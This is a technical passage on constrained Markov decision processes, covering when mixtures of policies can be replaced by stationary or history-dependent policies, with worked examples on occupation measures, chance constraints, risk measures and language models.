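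In the junction task, for example, the per-step mixture plays a and b with probability 1/2 at both junctions. That makes two extra actions, so three deterministic policies should be enough. The expected number of visits is 1/2 for each action at junction 1 and 1/4 for each action at junction 2. The policy "a, then a" can have a weight of at most 1/4, which accounts for all the expected visits to action a at junction 2. Switching that action gives "a, then b", which also gets 1/4 and accounts for the remaining visits to action a at junction 1. The remaining weight of 1/2 goes to "b, then b". Choosing one of these policies at the start of each run, with these weights, sends 1/4 of runs to X, 1/4 to H and 1/2 to Y, as per-step mixing does.

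Sometimes the chain contains a policy with a weight of zero. Denardo and colleagues give an example in which a run starts in one of two states, each with probability 1/2, and never leaves it. The policy chooses every action by flipping a fair coin. Two deterministic policies that differ in both states, each with a weight of 1/2, reproduce its occupation measure. The chain needs an intermediate policy to connect these two, and that policy has a weight of zero.

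For tasks that end, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) extend the count to arbitrary profiles and very general state spaces in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*. They show that a mixture of at most n + 1 deterministic stationary policies can match any achievable profile of n expected totals. One reward and K costs make K + 1 totals, so K + 2 policies are enough. An optimal policy needs at most K + 1 because its profile lies on the surface of the set of achievable profiles. Similarly, a point inside a triangle may have to be a mixture of all three corners, but a point on an edge needs at most two. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest number of policies that a given profile requires.

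A policy that uses the time step is an alternative to both the stationary policy and the mixture. In *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*, Feinberg and Shwartz show that some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, the policy may depend on time, but randomisation adds at most K actions in total, and dependence on time also adds at most K. Under such a policy, the agent makes only a limited number of random choices in each run.

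### Why deterministic policies are not enough

Engineers often prefer deterministic policies, which are easier to test and explain. But a finite problem has only finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so their profiles are isolated points, and the safety bounds may exclude the best ones, or all of them. In the fleet example, each of the three possible endings violates at least one cap.

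*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example with two kinds of cost, where the first action determines all later costs. Going left incurs 1 unit of the first cost at every later step, and going right incurs 1 unit of the second. The total discounted costs are (γ/(1 − γ), 0) for left and (0, γ/(1 − γ)) for right. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected total of 0.5 γ/(1 − γ) for each cost, and no policy can reduce either total further without raising the other. If each cost has a limit of 0.6 γ/(1 − γ), the randomized policy is safe and both deterministic policies are unsafe.

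Deterministic policies are also hard to optimise. An appendix to *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) shows this by turning the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items under a weight limit, into a decision process. The agent passes through one state per item and chooses or skips it. A chosen item adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, both scaled up to cancel the discounting. Each deterministic policy is then a way of packing the knapsack. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP. The paper states the result for a limit on the probability of exceeding the budget, but it also holds for a bound on expected cost, because a deterministic policy has only one possible run in this process.

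Randomisation makes the same problem easy. Suppose the weight limit is 10, one item has value 9 and weight 6, and two others each have value 7 and weight 5. The best deterministic policy takes the two lighter items and earns 14. A randomised policy can take the heavy item, which has the highest value per unit of weight, and add one of the others with probability 0.8. Its expected weight is 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 and its expected value is 9 + 0.8 × 7 = 14.6. It needs one extra action for one bound, in line with the count above. (In four runs out of five it carries a weight of 11, so it satisfies the limit only on average.)

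With two bounds, even finding a safe deterministic policy is NP-hard (McMahan, 2025, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). In the chain of items, suppose the weight of each chosen item counts towards one cost, the weight of each skipped item counts towards another, and both costs are limited to half the total weight. A safe deterministic policy then has to divide the items into two groups of equal weight, which is an NP-hard problem. A policy that tosses a fair coin for each item satisfies both limits. So does an equal mixture of taking everything and taking nothing, although each of those policies is unsafe on its own.

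*Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* reaches the same conclusion through another classic problem, finding a round trip that visits every place on a map exactly once. A deterministic policy picks one exit from each place, and the discounted number of visits to the starting point depends on how long the agent takes to return. Bounds on this number can force the round trip to have exactly as many steps as there are places.

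If a designer can tolerate slightly exceeding the bounds, McMahan's algorithm finds a deterministic policy that earns at least as much as the best safe one and exceeds each bound by at most a chosen margin. It runs in polynomial time for a fixed number of bounds. Deterministic policies are also sufficient in some continuous problems. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* proves that an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists under suitable continuity conditions if the starting distribution and the transitions are atomless, meaning that no single state has positive probability. The state then contains enough randomness to replace a coin flip. For instance, a robot whose position varies continuously could go left if a distant decimal digit of its position is even and right if it is odd.

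### Prices instead of bounds

Many methods replace each bound with a price. Let V(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, Cᵢ(π) its expected total of cost i, and uᵢ the limit on that cost. The designer picks a price λᵢ ≥ 0 for every cost and looks for the policy that maximises

V(π) − λ₁(C₁(π) − u₁) − … − λ_K(C_K(π) − u_K)

For fixed multipliers λ, this is an ordinary problem without constraints. Its best value, g(λ), is never below the reward of the best safe policy, because a safe policy incurs no penalty and may receive a bonus for staying under a limit. The lowest value of g over all nonnegative multipliers is therefore an upper bound on the best safe reward. The difference between this bound and the best safe reward is the duality gap.

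Paternain and colleagues prove that this gap is zero if the rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies every bound with room to spare. This is not obvious, because the expected reward is not a concave function of the action probabilities.

Let P(ξ) be the best reward a stationary policy can earn under the limits uᵢ + ξᵢ. The proof shows that P is concave, which by a general theorem of convex analysis makes the gap zero under Slater's condition. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for two sets of limits. A mixture of them satisfies the average of the two sets of limits and earns the average of the two rewards, but the mixture is not stationary and P covers only stationary policies. However, because the set of occupation measures is convex, there is a stationary policy whose occupation measure is the average of those of π₁ and π₂. This policy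 also satisfies the averaged limits and earns the averaged reward, so P at the averaged limits is at least the average of the two rewards.

The knapsack example shows why this step is needed. For deterministic policies, the best value is 9 at a weight limit of 6, 14 at a limit of 10 and 16 at a limit of 11. The straight line from the first point to the last passes through 14.6 at a limit of 10, so P dips below the line and is not concave. At that limit, the minimum of g is 14.6, reached at a multiplier of 1.4 per unit of weight. This minimum is the same whether or not the agent may randomise, because a problem without constraints always has a deterministic solution. The gap is therefore zero for randomised policies and 0.6 for deterministic ones.

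Even when the duality gap is zero, a policy that is optimal for the right Lagrange multiplier can be unsafe. With a multiplier of 1.4, taking all three items is as good as taking only the heavy one, although the three together weigh 16.

Slater's condition is important in the continuous problems that Paternain and colleagues study. It fails in the junction task, where no policy can have a hazard probability below the limit of zero. The condition is unnecessary in a finite problem, because the duality theorem for linear programs ensures that the duality gap is zero whenever a safe policy exists.

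*Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same averaging argument to show that if a single bound excludes every policy with the highest possible reward, the best safe policy lies exactly on that bound. If several bounds together exclude all those policies, an optimal safe policy must lie exactly on at least one bound. Otherwise the designer could mix in a small amount of one of the excluded highest-reward policies, stay safe and earn more reward.

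The best safe policy need not meet every cap exactly, however. If the designer of the fleet rewards only the robots that reach X, the best safe policy sends 60% to X and 40% to Y. It meets the caps on X and H exactly but stays below the cap on Y. No policy could meet all three caps exactly here, because the caps add up to 1.2 and the probabilities of the endings add up to 1.

### Costs with different discount factors

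Everything so far relies on one discount factor for the reward and all the costs, which is not always realistic. Feinberg and Shwartz note in *Mixed Criteria* that different kinds of cost can shrink at unrelated rates, as component prices and production costs do in the computer industry. A designer may also want to combine a short-term goal with a long-term one.

In the waiting task, suppose one total uses γ = 0.9 and another uses γ = 0.99. The fair mixture's share of time in state 2 is 0.45 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. A stationary policy that moves with probability p has a share of γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)). It matches the mixture at γ = 0.9 when p = 1/11, but with that p its share at γ = 0.99 is 0.9 rather than 0.495.

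| Policy in the waiting task | Share in state 2, γ = 0.9 | Share in state 2, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair start-of-run mixture | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| Moves with probability 1/11 at every step | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Moves with probability 1/101 at every step | 0.08 | 0.495 |
| Moves with probability 1/2 at step 0, never later | 0.45 | 0.495 |

No stationary policy matches both numbers, because the mixture has a separate occupation measure for each discount factor, and each is realised by a different stationary policy. Restricting the agent to stationary policies can therefore greatly reduce its reward. Suppose the reward is the agent's share of time in state 2 at γ = 0.9, and the safety cost is the same share at γ = 0.99, with a limit of 0.495. The mixture is safe and earns 0.45. A stationary policy is safe only if it moves with probability at most 1/101, which earns at most about 0.08.

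A mixture of safe policies is still safe here, because each of its expected totals is still an average of the individual policies' totals. The mixture no longer has a stationary replacement, but a policy that may also depend on the time step can replace it. The policy in the last row of the table matches the mixture at every step, and therefore for every discount factor.

Feinberg and Shwartz worked out in the 1990s how much a policy needs to depend on time. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* studies how to maximise a sum of rewards with different discount factors, with no safety bounds. Even in a finite problem, every stationary policy, including randomised ones, can fall short of the optimum by at least some fixed amount. But a finite problem always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends on the state and the time, and from some step onwards only on the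 state. Time stops mattering because the total with the largest discount factor eventually dominates. After 50 steps, a reward discounted at 0.9 has less than 1% of the weight of one discounted at 0.99.

With bounds, the agent may also need to randomise, but only early in the run. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that, if any safe policy exists, there is an optimal one that is deterministic and stationary from some step onwards. Before that step, the policy may depend on time and randomise, and randomisation adds at most as many actions as there are bounds.

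Adding the time step to the state turns the problem back into a standard one, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria*, but it makes the number of states infinite. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* gives a practical algorithm for minimising one cost under one bound with a different discount factor. Finding the best stationary policy under bounds with different discount factors is NP-hard, according to *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, find policies that are both stationary and deterministic using mixed integer programming, a standard method for problems with yes-or-no choices.

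*A Weighted Markov Decision Process* shows that, for a combination of a discounted reward and a long-run average, randomised stationary policies can do better than deterministic ones, time-dependent policies can do better than both, and an optimal policy may not exist.

### Bounds that apply after the start of the run

A bound on an expected total limits the expectation taken at the start of a run. A designer may also want to limit the expected cost from later points, for example from when a robot enters a crowded area. Gan and Mandal (2026) study this stricter requirement in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. After every history that can occur, the expected discounted cost from then on must stay below a limit that depends on the current state.

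In one example, a run starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and then moves to state 3. There the agent can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or do nothing. The cost limit is 0 starting from state 1, and 1 starting from state 2 or 3. A policy with memory can take the costly action only in runs that started in state 2, and earn γ/2 on average. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities in state 3 wherever the run started, so it has to do nothing to meet the limit from state 1, and earns zero.

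Such limits can also make the realising policy of a mixture of two safe stationary policies unsafe. In one version of the junction task, one run in ten starts at junction 2, and the designer might allow no expected cost from junction 1 but a cost of up to 1 from junction 2. Policies A and B respect both limits, and so does their mixture. The realising policy of the fair mixture breaks the limit for junction 1 because it moves some of the cost from runs that start at junction 2 to runs that start at junction 1.

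Feinstein and colleagues describe a related problem with starting states. If a designer picks an achievable list of costs for each starting state separately, there may be no single policy that achieves all of them, even if the policy can depend on the time step. When the limits concern only the starting state, this is easily fixed by recording the starting state as part of the state. The agent can then distinguish a run that began at junction 2 from one that arrived there later, each limit becomes an ordinary bound on an expected total, and the realisation theorem applies again.

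A policy needs more memory when the limits must hold after every history. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy under such limits is NP-hard, but that a nearly optimal policy with memory can be computed in polynomial time if it may exceed each limit by a small margin. In the exact version of their method, the agent replaces its whole history with two numbers, the expected reward and the expected cost that it still has to achieve from the current state, and updates them at every step.

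## Equal averages, different runs

All the bounds so far limit an average over many runs, but designers often care about each individual run too. For example, a patient must never receive more than a certain dose, and a drone's battery must last until it lands. A stationary policy can match a mixture in every expected total and still produce runs that the mixture never would.

### The two-payment task

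A task with two decisions shows this. The agent visits state 1, then state 2, and then the run ends. In each state, it chooses an action with a cost of either 1 or 0. Policy A incurs a cost only in state 1, and policy B only in state 2. Every run of either policy has a total cost of exactly 1, so both stay within a cap of 1 on every run. Their mixture does too, because each of its runs follows either A or B from start to finish.

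Under a fair mixture, the agent incurs a cost in half of its visits to each state. The realising policy reproduces this by incurring a cost with probability 1/2 in each of states 1 and 2. The two choices are independent because the policy depends only on the current state, and state 2 doesn't record whether the agent incurred a cost in state 1. The expected cost is still 1, but single runs cost 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The runs that cost 2 exceed a cap that neither original policy ever exceeds.

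In the junction task, the realising policy avoided the hazard because only policy A ever reaches junction 2, so being there meant that the coin flip had chosen A. In the two-payment task, both policies visit both states exactly once, so the state gives no information about which policy was chosen, and the realising policy is the same as per-step mixing.

Other stationary policies have the same problem. If the agent incurs the cost with probability p in state 1 and q in state 2, it breaks the cap in a share pq of its runs, so it keeps to the cap only if it never incurs the cost in one of the two states. Sometimes the designer loses nothing by this and can use A, but in other problems the restriction lowers the reward. Suppose a cleaning robot passes through two flats, and vacuuming each one earns a reward of 1 and makes one unit of noise. No run may make more than one unit, and the residents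 of each flat accept noise in at most half of all runs. An equal mixture of "first flat only" and "second flat only" meets all these limits and earns 1 on average. A stationary policy must always skip one flat and can vacuum the other in at most half of its runs, so it earns at most 1/2 on average.

How often runs of the realising policy exceed the cap depends on how far the cap is above the average cost. In a version of the task with 100 states, where A incurs a cost of 1 in each odd-numbered state and B in each even-numbered one, every run of the mixture costs exactly 50. Under the realising policy, the cost is distributed like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. About 46% of its runs would exceed a cap of 50, but fewer than 2% would exceed a cap of 60.

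### What the occupation measure leaves out

A policy's law of runs is its probability distribution over whole runs. Two policies with the same law have the same occupation measure, as Denardo and colleagues note, because each entry of the occupation measure is a sum of probabilities of events within a run. The reverse is false. In the two-payment task, the mixture and its realising policy have the same occupation measure, yet half the runs of the realising policy have probability zero under the mixture.

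A randomised stationary policy can be split into a mixture of deterministic ones with the same occupation measure, but the mixture may not have the same law, which is the probability distribution over whole runs. Denardo and colleagues cite a 1987 example by Feinberg of a process with only two deterministic stationary policies. In that process, no stationary policy that truly randomises has the same law as any mixture of the two.

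The waiting task is also of this kind. Its only deterministic stationary policies are "always stay" and "move at once". An agent that moves with probability 1/11 at every step will sometimes stay once and then move, which never happens under a mixture of those two. To match the agent's law, a mixture needs components that use the time step, such as "move at step 3". Choosing "move at step n" with probability 1/11 × (10/11)ⁿ gives the same law. In general, Denardo and colleagues report that every policy has the same law as some mixture of deterministic policies, provided that these may depend on the history.

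### A case where the realising policy is steadier

Runs can also become more alike when the decisions within them are no longer linked. In the waiting task with γ = 0.9, an agent that enters state 2 at step k spends a share 0.9ᵏ of its discounted time there. Under the fair mixture, this share is 0.9 in half of the runs and zero in the other half. Under the realising policy, the agent moves with probability 1/11 at each step, so entries are spread over the whole run.

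| Share of discounted time in state 2 | Fair mixture | Realising policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Runs that ever enter state 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Runs with a share above 0.1 | 50% | 86% |
| Runs with a share above 0.8 | 50% | 17% |
| Variance | 0.2025 | 0.077 |
| Average over the worst half of runs | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Average over the worst tenth of runs | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Whether the mixture or the realising policy is safer depends on how state 2 causes harm. If a single visit causes irreversible damage, the realising policy is twice as bad, because every run eventually reaches state 2. It is the better choice if only early entry is dangerous. The discounted average doesn't show which is safer, because one run with a share of 0.9 contributes as much to it as two runs with a share of 0.45 each.

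### Bounds on probability, variance and the worst runs

A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad run. However a bad run is defined, its probability under the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the two original policies, so the mixture satisfies any chance constraint that both of them satisfy. The realising policy may violate such a constraint. In the two-payment task, the probability that a run costs more than 1 is zero under both original policies but 1/4 under the realising policy.

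Some chance constraints are bounds on an expected total. In the junction task, the agent enters the hazard at most once, so the probability of ending there equals the expected number of entries. The realising policy preserves this number. The same holds for any event that can happen only once per run and can be identified from the current state and action. If the agent can enter a danger zone several times, the expected number of entries does not equal the probability of entering at all.

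Choosing between two policies by a coin toss at the start can break a limit on variance even when each policy satisfies it. The variance of a mixture is the weighted average of the two variances plus w(1 − w) times the squared difference between the two means. In the waiting task, both original policies have zero variance, so the mixture's variance of 0.2025 comes entirely from the second term. Under a variance limit of 0.1, "always stay" and "move at once" are both acceptable, but their fair mixture is not. The realising policy, with a variance of 0.077, is acceptable. In the two-payment task, by contrast, the mixture has zero variance and the realising policy has a variance of 1/2.

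Financial risk managers often use conditional value at risk, the average cost over a fixed share of the worst runs. A mixture can exceed a limit on this measure, too, even when both of its components satisfy it. Suppose one policy always costs 1, while another costs 2 in a quarter of its runs and nothing in the rest. Over the worst half of its runs, each policy costs 1 on average. Their fair mixture costs 2 in one eighth of all runs and 1 in half of them. Its worst half therefore includes one eighth of all runs at 2 and three eighths at 1, for an average of 1.25.

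Some limits on risk do carry over to the realising policy. Haskell and Jain (2012), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, restrict the distribution of single-step rewards. They choose a benchmark distribution and require that, for every level η in a range, the long-run average shortfall of the step reward below η is no worse than the benchmark's. This covers the preferences of risk-averse decision makers in general, so the designer doesn't have to pick one utility function. The shortfall at a given step depends only on the current state and action, so each requirement is linear in the occupation measure, and a linear program finds the best policy. However, these requirements do not control how totals vary between runs. In the two-payment task, half of all steps cost 1 under both the mixture and the realising policy, and only the distribution of total costs differs.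 Haskell and Jain mention earlier work on the conditional value at risk of a total cost, which argued that occupation-measure methods do not apply there and used an iterative algorithm instead.

### Tossing the coin on purpose

In chance-constrained control, some engineers deliberately use the coin toss because it lowers the expected cost. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) starts with the example of a driver who may fail to arrive in at most 1% of trips. Path A has an expected cost of 20 and fails in 0.5% of trips, while path B has an expected cost of 10 and fails in 1.5%. A driver limited to one path must take A. A driver who tosses a fair coin before setting off to choose between the paths fails in exactly 1% of trips, which meets the limit, and has an expected cost of 15.

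The paper proves that K + 1 plans are also enough for K constraints when states and actions are continuous, and that the reduction in expected cost compared with the best single plan equals the duality gap. On 200 random problems in which a vehicle had to pass four square obstacles, the coin toss lowered the expected cost in 37 cases, often only marginally, and made no difference in the other 163.

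The benefit of mixing policies can also be large. In a path-planning problem with a risk limit of 2%, the best single policy took a detour with an expected length of 130.8 and hit an obstacle in 0.64% of runs. A shorter route of 98.7 was too risky, at 2.28%. Choosing the shorter route with probability 83% and the detour otherwise gave an expected length of 104.2 and a risk of exactly 2%.

Ono and colleagues also apply the method to a Mars landing with a failure limit of 0.1%. The optimal mixture aims for one site with probability 84.9% and a second with probability 15.1%. The second site is slightly better for the mission, but its failure probability is 0.574%, above the limit. For a fleet of 1,000 landers, the mixture can naturally be read as sending 849 to the first site and 151 to the second. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that with a single lander, the limit may no longer hold for someone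 who knows which site was randomly chosen. A designer responsible for a single mission might reasonably reject such a plan.

*Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) solves a related problem exactly for finitely many states and actions. For example, the agent may be required to stay inside a safe region for the whole run with at least a given probability. The agent's current position does not show whether it has left the region before, so the paper adds a flag to the state that starts at 1 and drops permanently to 0 once the agent leaves. The probability of a safe run is then the expected value of the flag at the end, which is an ordinary expected total.

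Their method uses two linear programs to find the right penalty for failure and the policies that are optimal under that penalty. It then tosses a coin to choose between the lowest-cost and the safest of these policies. In one test, a simulated vehicle had to reach a target with a probability of at least 60%. The lower-cost policy succeeded in 51.7% of runs at a cost of 10.45, and the safer one in 64.0% at a cost of 13.57. The mixture reached exactly 60% at a cost of 12.55, about half the cost of the safest possible policy. These figures are for a coarse grid model. In a simulation of the original continuous motion, the success rate fell to 55.8%, so the error from the grid mattered more than the choice between mixing two policies and using a single one.

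Once the flag is part of the state, the coin is no longer essential, because a policy that conditions on the position, the flag and the time step can match the mixture's expected cost and probability of success. But Schmid and colleagues warn that optimal policies under such constraints can become "hedonistic" and deliberately violate the safety requirement to benefit from low-cost runs. After the first failure the flag is already at 0, so nothing the agent does later makes the run count as worse.

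### Objectives judged on a few runs

The same difficulty affects goals other than safety limits, such as exploring all states evenly or imitating an expert, where the reward depends on the agent's overall pattern of visits. The usual method applies a function F to the occupation measure, which is already an average over runs. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) points out that a trading strategy or a robot often gets only one real run. The relevant quantity is then the average of F over the visit patterns of single runs, which differs from F of the average pattern when F is non-linear. This affects imitation, exploration and conditional value at risk, but not expected rewards with linear constraints.

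In one experiment, the agent has six steps to visit three states as evenly as possible. The best policy for a single run is deterministic, remembers where the agent has been, and visits the states perfectly evenly every time. The policy with the most even average pattern of visits randomises in all three states, and some of its runs are uneven. The paper also gives an upper bound on the loss from optimising the average pattern when the agent will be judged on n runs. The bound is proportional to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it.

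Mutti and colleagues suggested that the difference fades when runs go on for ever. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that with discounting it does not. (They credit Derman's 1970 book with first noticing that the two kinds of objective differ.) For a strongly convex penalty f and K runs, they prove that

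average penalty over K runs − penalty of the average pattern ≥ c/(2K) × sum of variances

where c measures how strongly f curves, and the variances are those of the discounted shares of time in a single run.

The waiting task shows the size of this effect. Let the penalty be the sum of the squared shares of the two states, which is lowest when the agent divides its time evenly. The average shares are 0.55 and 0.45 for the mixture and for its realising policy, so the penalty of the average pattern is 0.505 for both. Judged on single runs, the mixture has an average penalty of 0.91 and the realising policy one of 0.66. With ten runs the figures are 0.55 and 0.52. (For this penalty c is 2, and the bound holds with equality.)

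In a follow-up paper, *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) study what kind of policy is best for a single discounted run. They construct problems in which every stationary policy does worse than some policy that also uses the time step, and every policy that uses only the state and time step does worse than some policy that uses the history. If the run is cut off after a fixed number of steps, the agent only needs to remember its running occupancy, the discounted count of each state-action pair so far. When the running occupancy is added to the state, some deterministic policy is optimal.

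The planning problem is NP-hard even for a smooth convex penalty. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. As in the knapsack example, the agent takes or skips one number in each state, and the penalty is the squared distance between its sum and the target. A penalty of zero is possible only if the required subset exists, so finding the minimum penalty also solves the subset-sum problem. Approximate planning can still work well in practice. In the paper's tests, a tree search that looks ahead from the current state and record beat the best average-based policy in eight of nine cases and roughly equalled it in the ninth.

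### Letting the policy see the past

The realising policy breaks the cap in the two-payment task because it cannot tell whether the agent has already paid. If the policy may use the whole history h, meaning all states and actions so far, it can match the mixture's law of runs exactly. Let L₁(h) be the product of the probabilities that π₁ gives to the actions in h, and define L₂(h) in the same way for π₂. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin picked π₁, given the history, is

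b(h) = w L₁(h) / [ w L₁(h) + (1 − w) L₂(h) ]

The new policy averages the action probabilities with this weight:

π(a | h) = b(h) π₁(a | h) + (1 − b(h)) π₂(a | h)

To check this, let m(h) be the denominator of b(h). Substituting the first formula into the second gives π(a | h) = m(h, a)/m(h), where (h, a) is the history extended by the action a. When we multiply these ratios over a whole run, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving w L₁ + (1 − w) L₂ for the complete run. This is the mixture's probability of choosing those actions. The environment responds to given actions in the same way under all the policies, so each whole run also has the same probability under π as under the mixture.

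In the two-payment task, the agent pays in state 1 with probability 1/2. If it has paid, the coin must have picked A, so b(h) is 1 and the agent pays nothing in state 2. If it has not paid, b(h) is 0 and it pays in state 2. Every run again costs exactly 1.

A policy that uses the history can infer the coin toss from its own past actions. The formula for b(h) doesn't include the transition probabilities, starting distribution or discount factor, so this policy still matches the mixture if the environment changes, unlike the ordinary realising policy.

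This result is the one-player case of a game theory theorem that Harold Kuhn published in 1953. A player who picks a complete plan at random before the game uses a mixed strategy, and one who randomises afresh at each decision uses a behaviour strategy. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) states that if players have perfect recall, meaning they never forget what they knew or did, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives each ending of the game the same probability. Without perfect recall, such a behaviour strategy may not exist. The textbook gives a one-player game with four endings in which no behaviour strategy reaches the first and the last with probability 1/2 each. A stationary policy has the same problem in the two-payment task.

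*Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) extends the theorem to players who may not know all the available moves. Its behaviour strategy is built the same way as b(h). At each point of the game, take the total probability of the plans that could have led there. The probability of an action is the share of that total held by plans that choose it.

### How much of the past is enough

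To keep the whole history, Mutti and colleagues treat every possible history as a separate state, and the number of these states grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten original states and twenty steps, there are already more than 10²⁰ histories. However, a short summary of the history is often enough.

If π₁ and π₂ are stationary, the agent needs only the current state and the number b, because it can update b after each action:

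new b = b π₁(a | s) / [ b π₁(a | s) + (1 − b) π₂(a | s) ]

On this enlarged state the policy is stationary, and it still matches the mixture's law. Storing the result of a coin toss instead of b would take even less memory, but the result would exist before the agent acts, and somebody could know it in advance, as in the Mars example. With b, the policy randomizes only when the agent chooses its actions.

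A designer concerned with how one total cost varies between runs can instead add the cost so far to the state. In a task that always ends, the enlarged final state includes the run's total cost. The realisation theorem applies to the enlarged process, so its realising policy gives every possible total the same probability as the mixture does. The policy therefore matches the mixture on every chance constraint, variance and tail average of that cost. It also has the same violations as the mixture, such as the average of 1.25 over the worst half of runs.

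Individual runs may still differ. Suppose the two-payment task continues with a third state, where A turns left and B turns right at no cost. By then the agent has paid exactly 1 in every run, so the cost so far is the same whichever policy the coin picked. The realising policy on the enlarged state turns left half the time, regardless of what happened earlier, while under the mixture the agent turns left only if it paid in the first state.

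For discounted costs, the summary must also include the time step, because the same cost counts for less later in the run. In the waiting task with a cost in state 2, for example, the cost so far is zero while the agent stays in state 1, so the agent needs the time step to tell whether the moment for moving has passed.

### Language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its probabilities for the next token depend on all the text so far. If we treat that text as the state and the next token as the action, the state contains the whole history, so every policy that uses the history is also stationary.

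In this setting, the occupation measure does determine the probability distribution over runs. A given text can occur only at the step t that matches its length, and it can arise in only one way. Its occupation is therefore (1 − γ)γᵗ times its probability, and dividing by that factor recovers the probability. The realising policy of a mixture of two language models thus matches the mixture in every respect, including whether it meets limits on single conversations. This policy uses the weight b(h), where L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the tokens written so far. Text from a user or a tool does not affect the weight, because it comes from the environment.

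Suppose one model always answers in French and the other in English, and a fair coin flip determines which one is used. If the first token is "Le", which has probability 0.2 under the French model and 0.001 under the English one, the weight on the French model rises from 0.5 to 0.995. The combined model then continues in French. Averaging the two models' probabilities with a fixed weight of 0.5 at every token would keep mixing in English words.

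The two-payment task has a counterpart here. Suppose a dangerous recipe has two parts, each harmless without the other. One model reveals only the first part when asked and the other reveals only the second, so neither gives away the whole recipe. A combined model with weight b(h) doesn't either, because once it has revealed the first part, its weight on the second model is zero. This protection ends if the conversation outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) and the first answer drops out, because the remaining text no longer shows which part the model has already revealed.

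## Costs that are not discounted: long-run averages and unbounded totals

Discounting gives almost no weight to harm in the distant future. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 1,000 counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same cost at the start. The designer of a data network that runs for years may prefer to weight every step equally. The total cost then usually grows without limit, so the natural measure is the long-run average cost per step. If the task ends, the designer can use the undiscounted total instead. A stationary policy can fail to reproduce a mixture under either measure.

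### Frequencies in place of discounted shares

The counterpart of the occupation measure is the long-run frequency of each pair of state and action:

x(s, a) = limit of (1/T) Σ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) as T grows

where the sum runs over the first T steps. With finitely many states and actions, the average cost is Σ x(s, a) c(s, a), and the frequencies of a mixture are the weighted averages of the original ones, as before.

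The limit need not exist. An agent can alternate between two actions in blocks, each far longer than all earlier blocks together, so that the share of the first action keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) use such a policy to show that the scoring rule matters. Their example has two criteria, and each action does well on a different one. If the designer judges each criterion by its most favourable moments, the alternating policy scores almost perfectly on both, which no stationary policy can do. Altman and Shwartz therefore judge the constrained costs by their least favourable moments, and this section does the same.

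### Environments where every policy settles in one place

Long-run frequencies satisfy flow equations without a starting term:

x(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a)

The expected number of visits to s′ in steps 0 to T − 1 differs from the expected number in steps 1 to T by at most one, so the difference divided by T goes to zero as T grows. We can again define a stationary policy by π(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s). In the discounted proof, the factor γ guaranteed that the equations for this policy had only one solution. Without γ, something else has to rule out a second solution.

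The usual assumption is the unichain condition. A recurrent class is a set of states that a run never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. An environment is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class, possibly with other states that a run passes through on the way. It is enough to check the deterministic policies, because if a randomised policy had two recurrent classes, picking one of the actions it uses in each state would give a deterministic policy that cannot leave either class.

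In a finite unichain environment, the flow equations for a fixed policy have exactly one solution that adds up to 1, so division works as before. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) states that the frequencies history-dependent policies can achieve form a convex set, and that stationary policies achieve all of them. The paper applies this to users who compare pairs of outcomes instead of scoring each one. Such preferences can be cyclic, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. A stationary policy can still be optimal, because the criterion depends on a policy only through its frequencies. The result is much older than this paper. Altman and Shwartz credit Derman, and later Hordijk and Kallenberg, with conditions under which stationary policies achieve every frequency in the finite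 case.

For example, if an agent in state 2 of the waiting task instead falls back to state 1 with probability 0.1 at each step, then in the long run it spends no time in state 2 under "always stay" and 10/11 of its time there under "move at once". The fair mixture of these policies has x(1, stay) = 1/2, x(1, move) = 1/22 and x(2) = 5/11. Dividing 1/22 by the total for state 1, 6/11, gives a probability of moving of 1/12. An agent that follows this policy spends an average of 12 steps in state 1 and then 10 in state 2, so it spends 10/22, or 5/11, of its time in state 2, as in the mixture.

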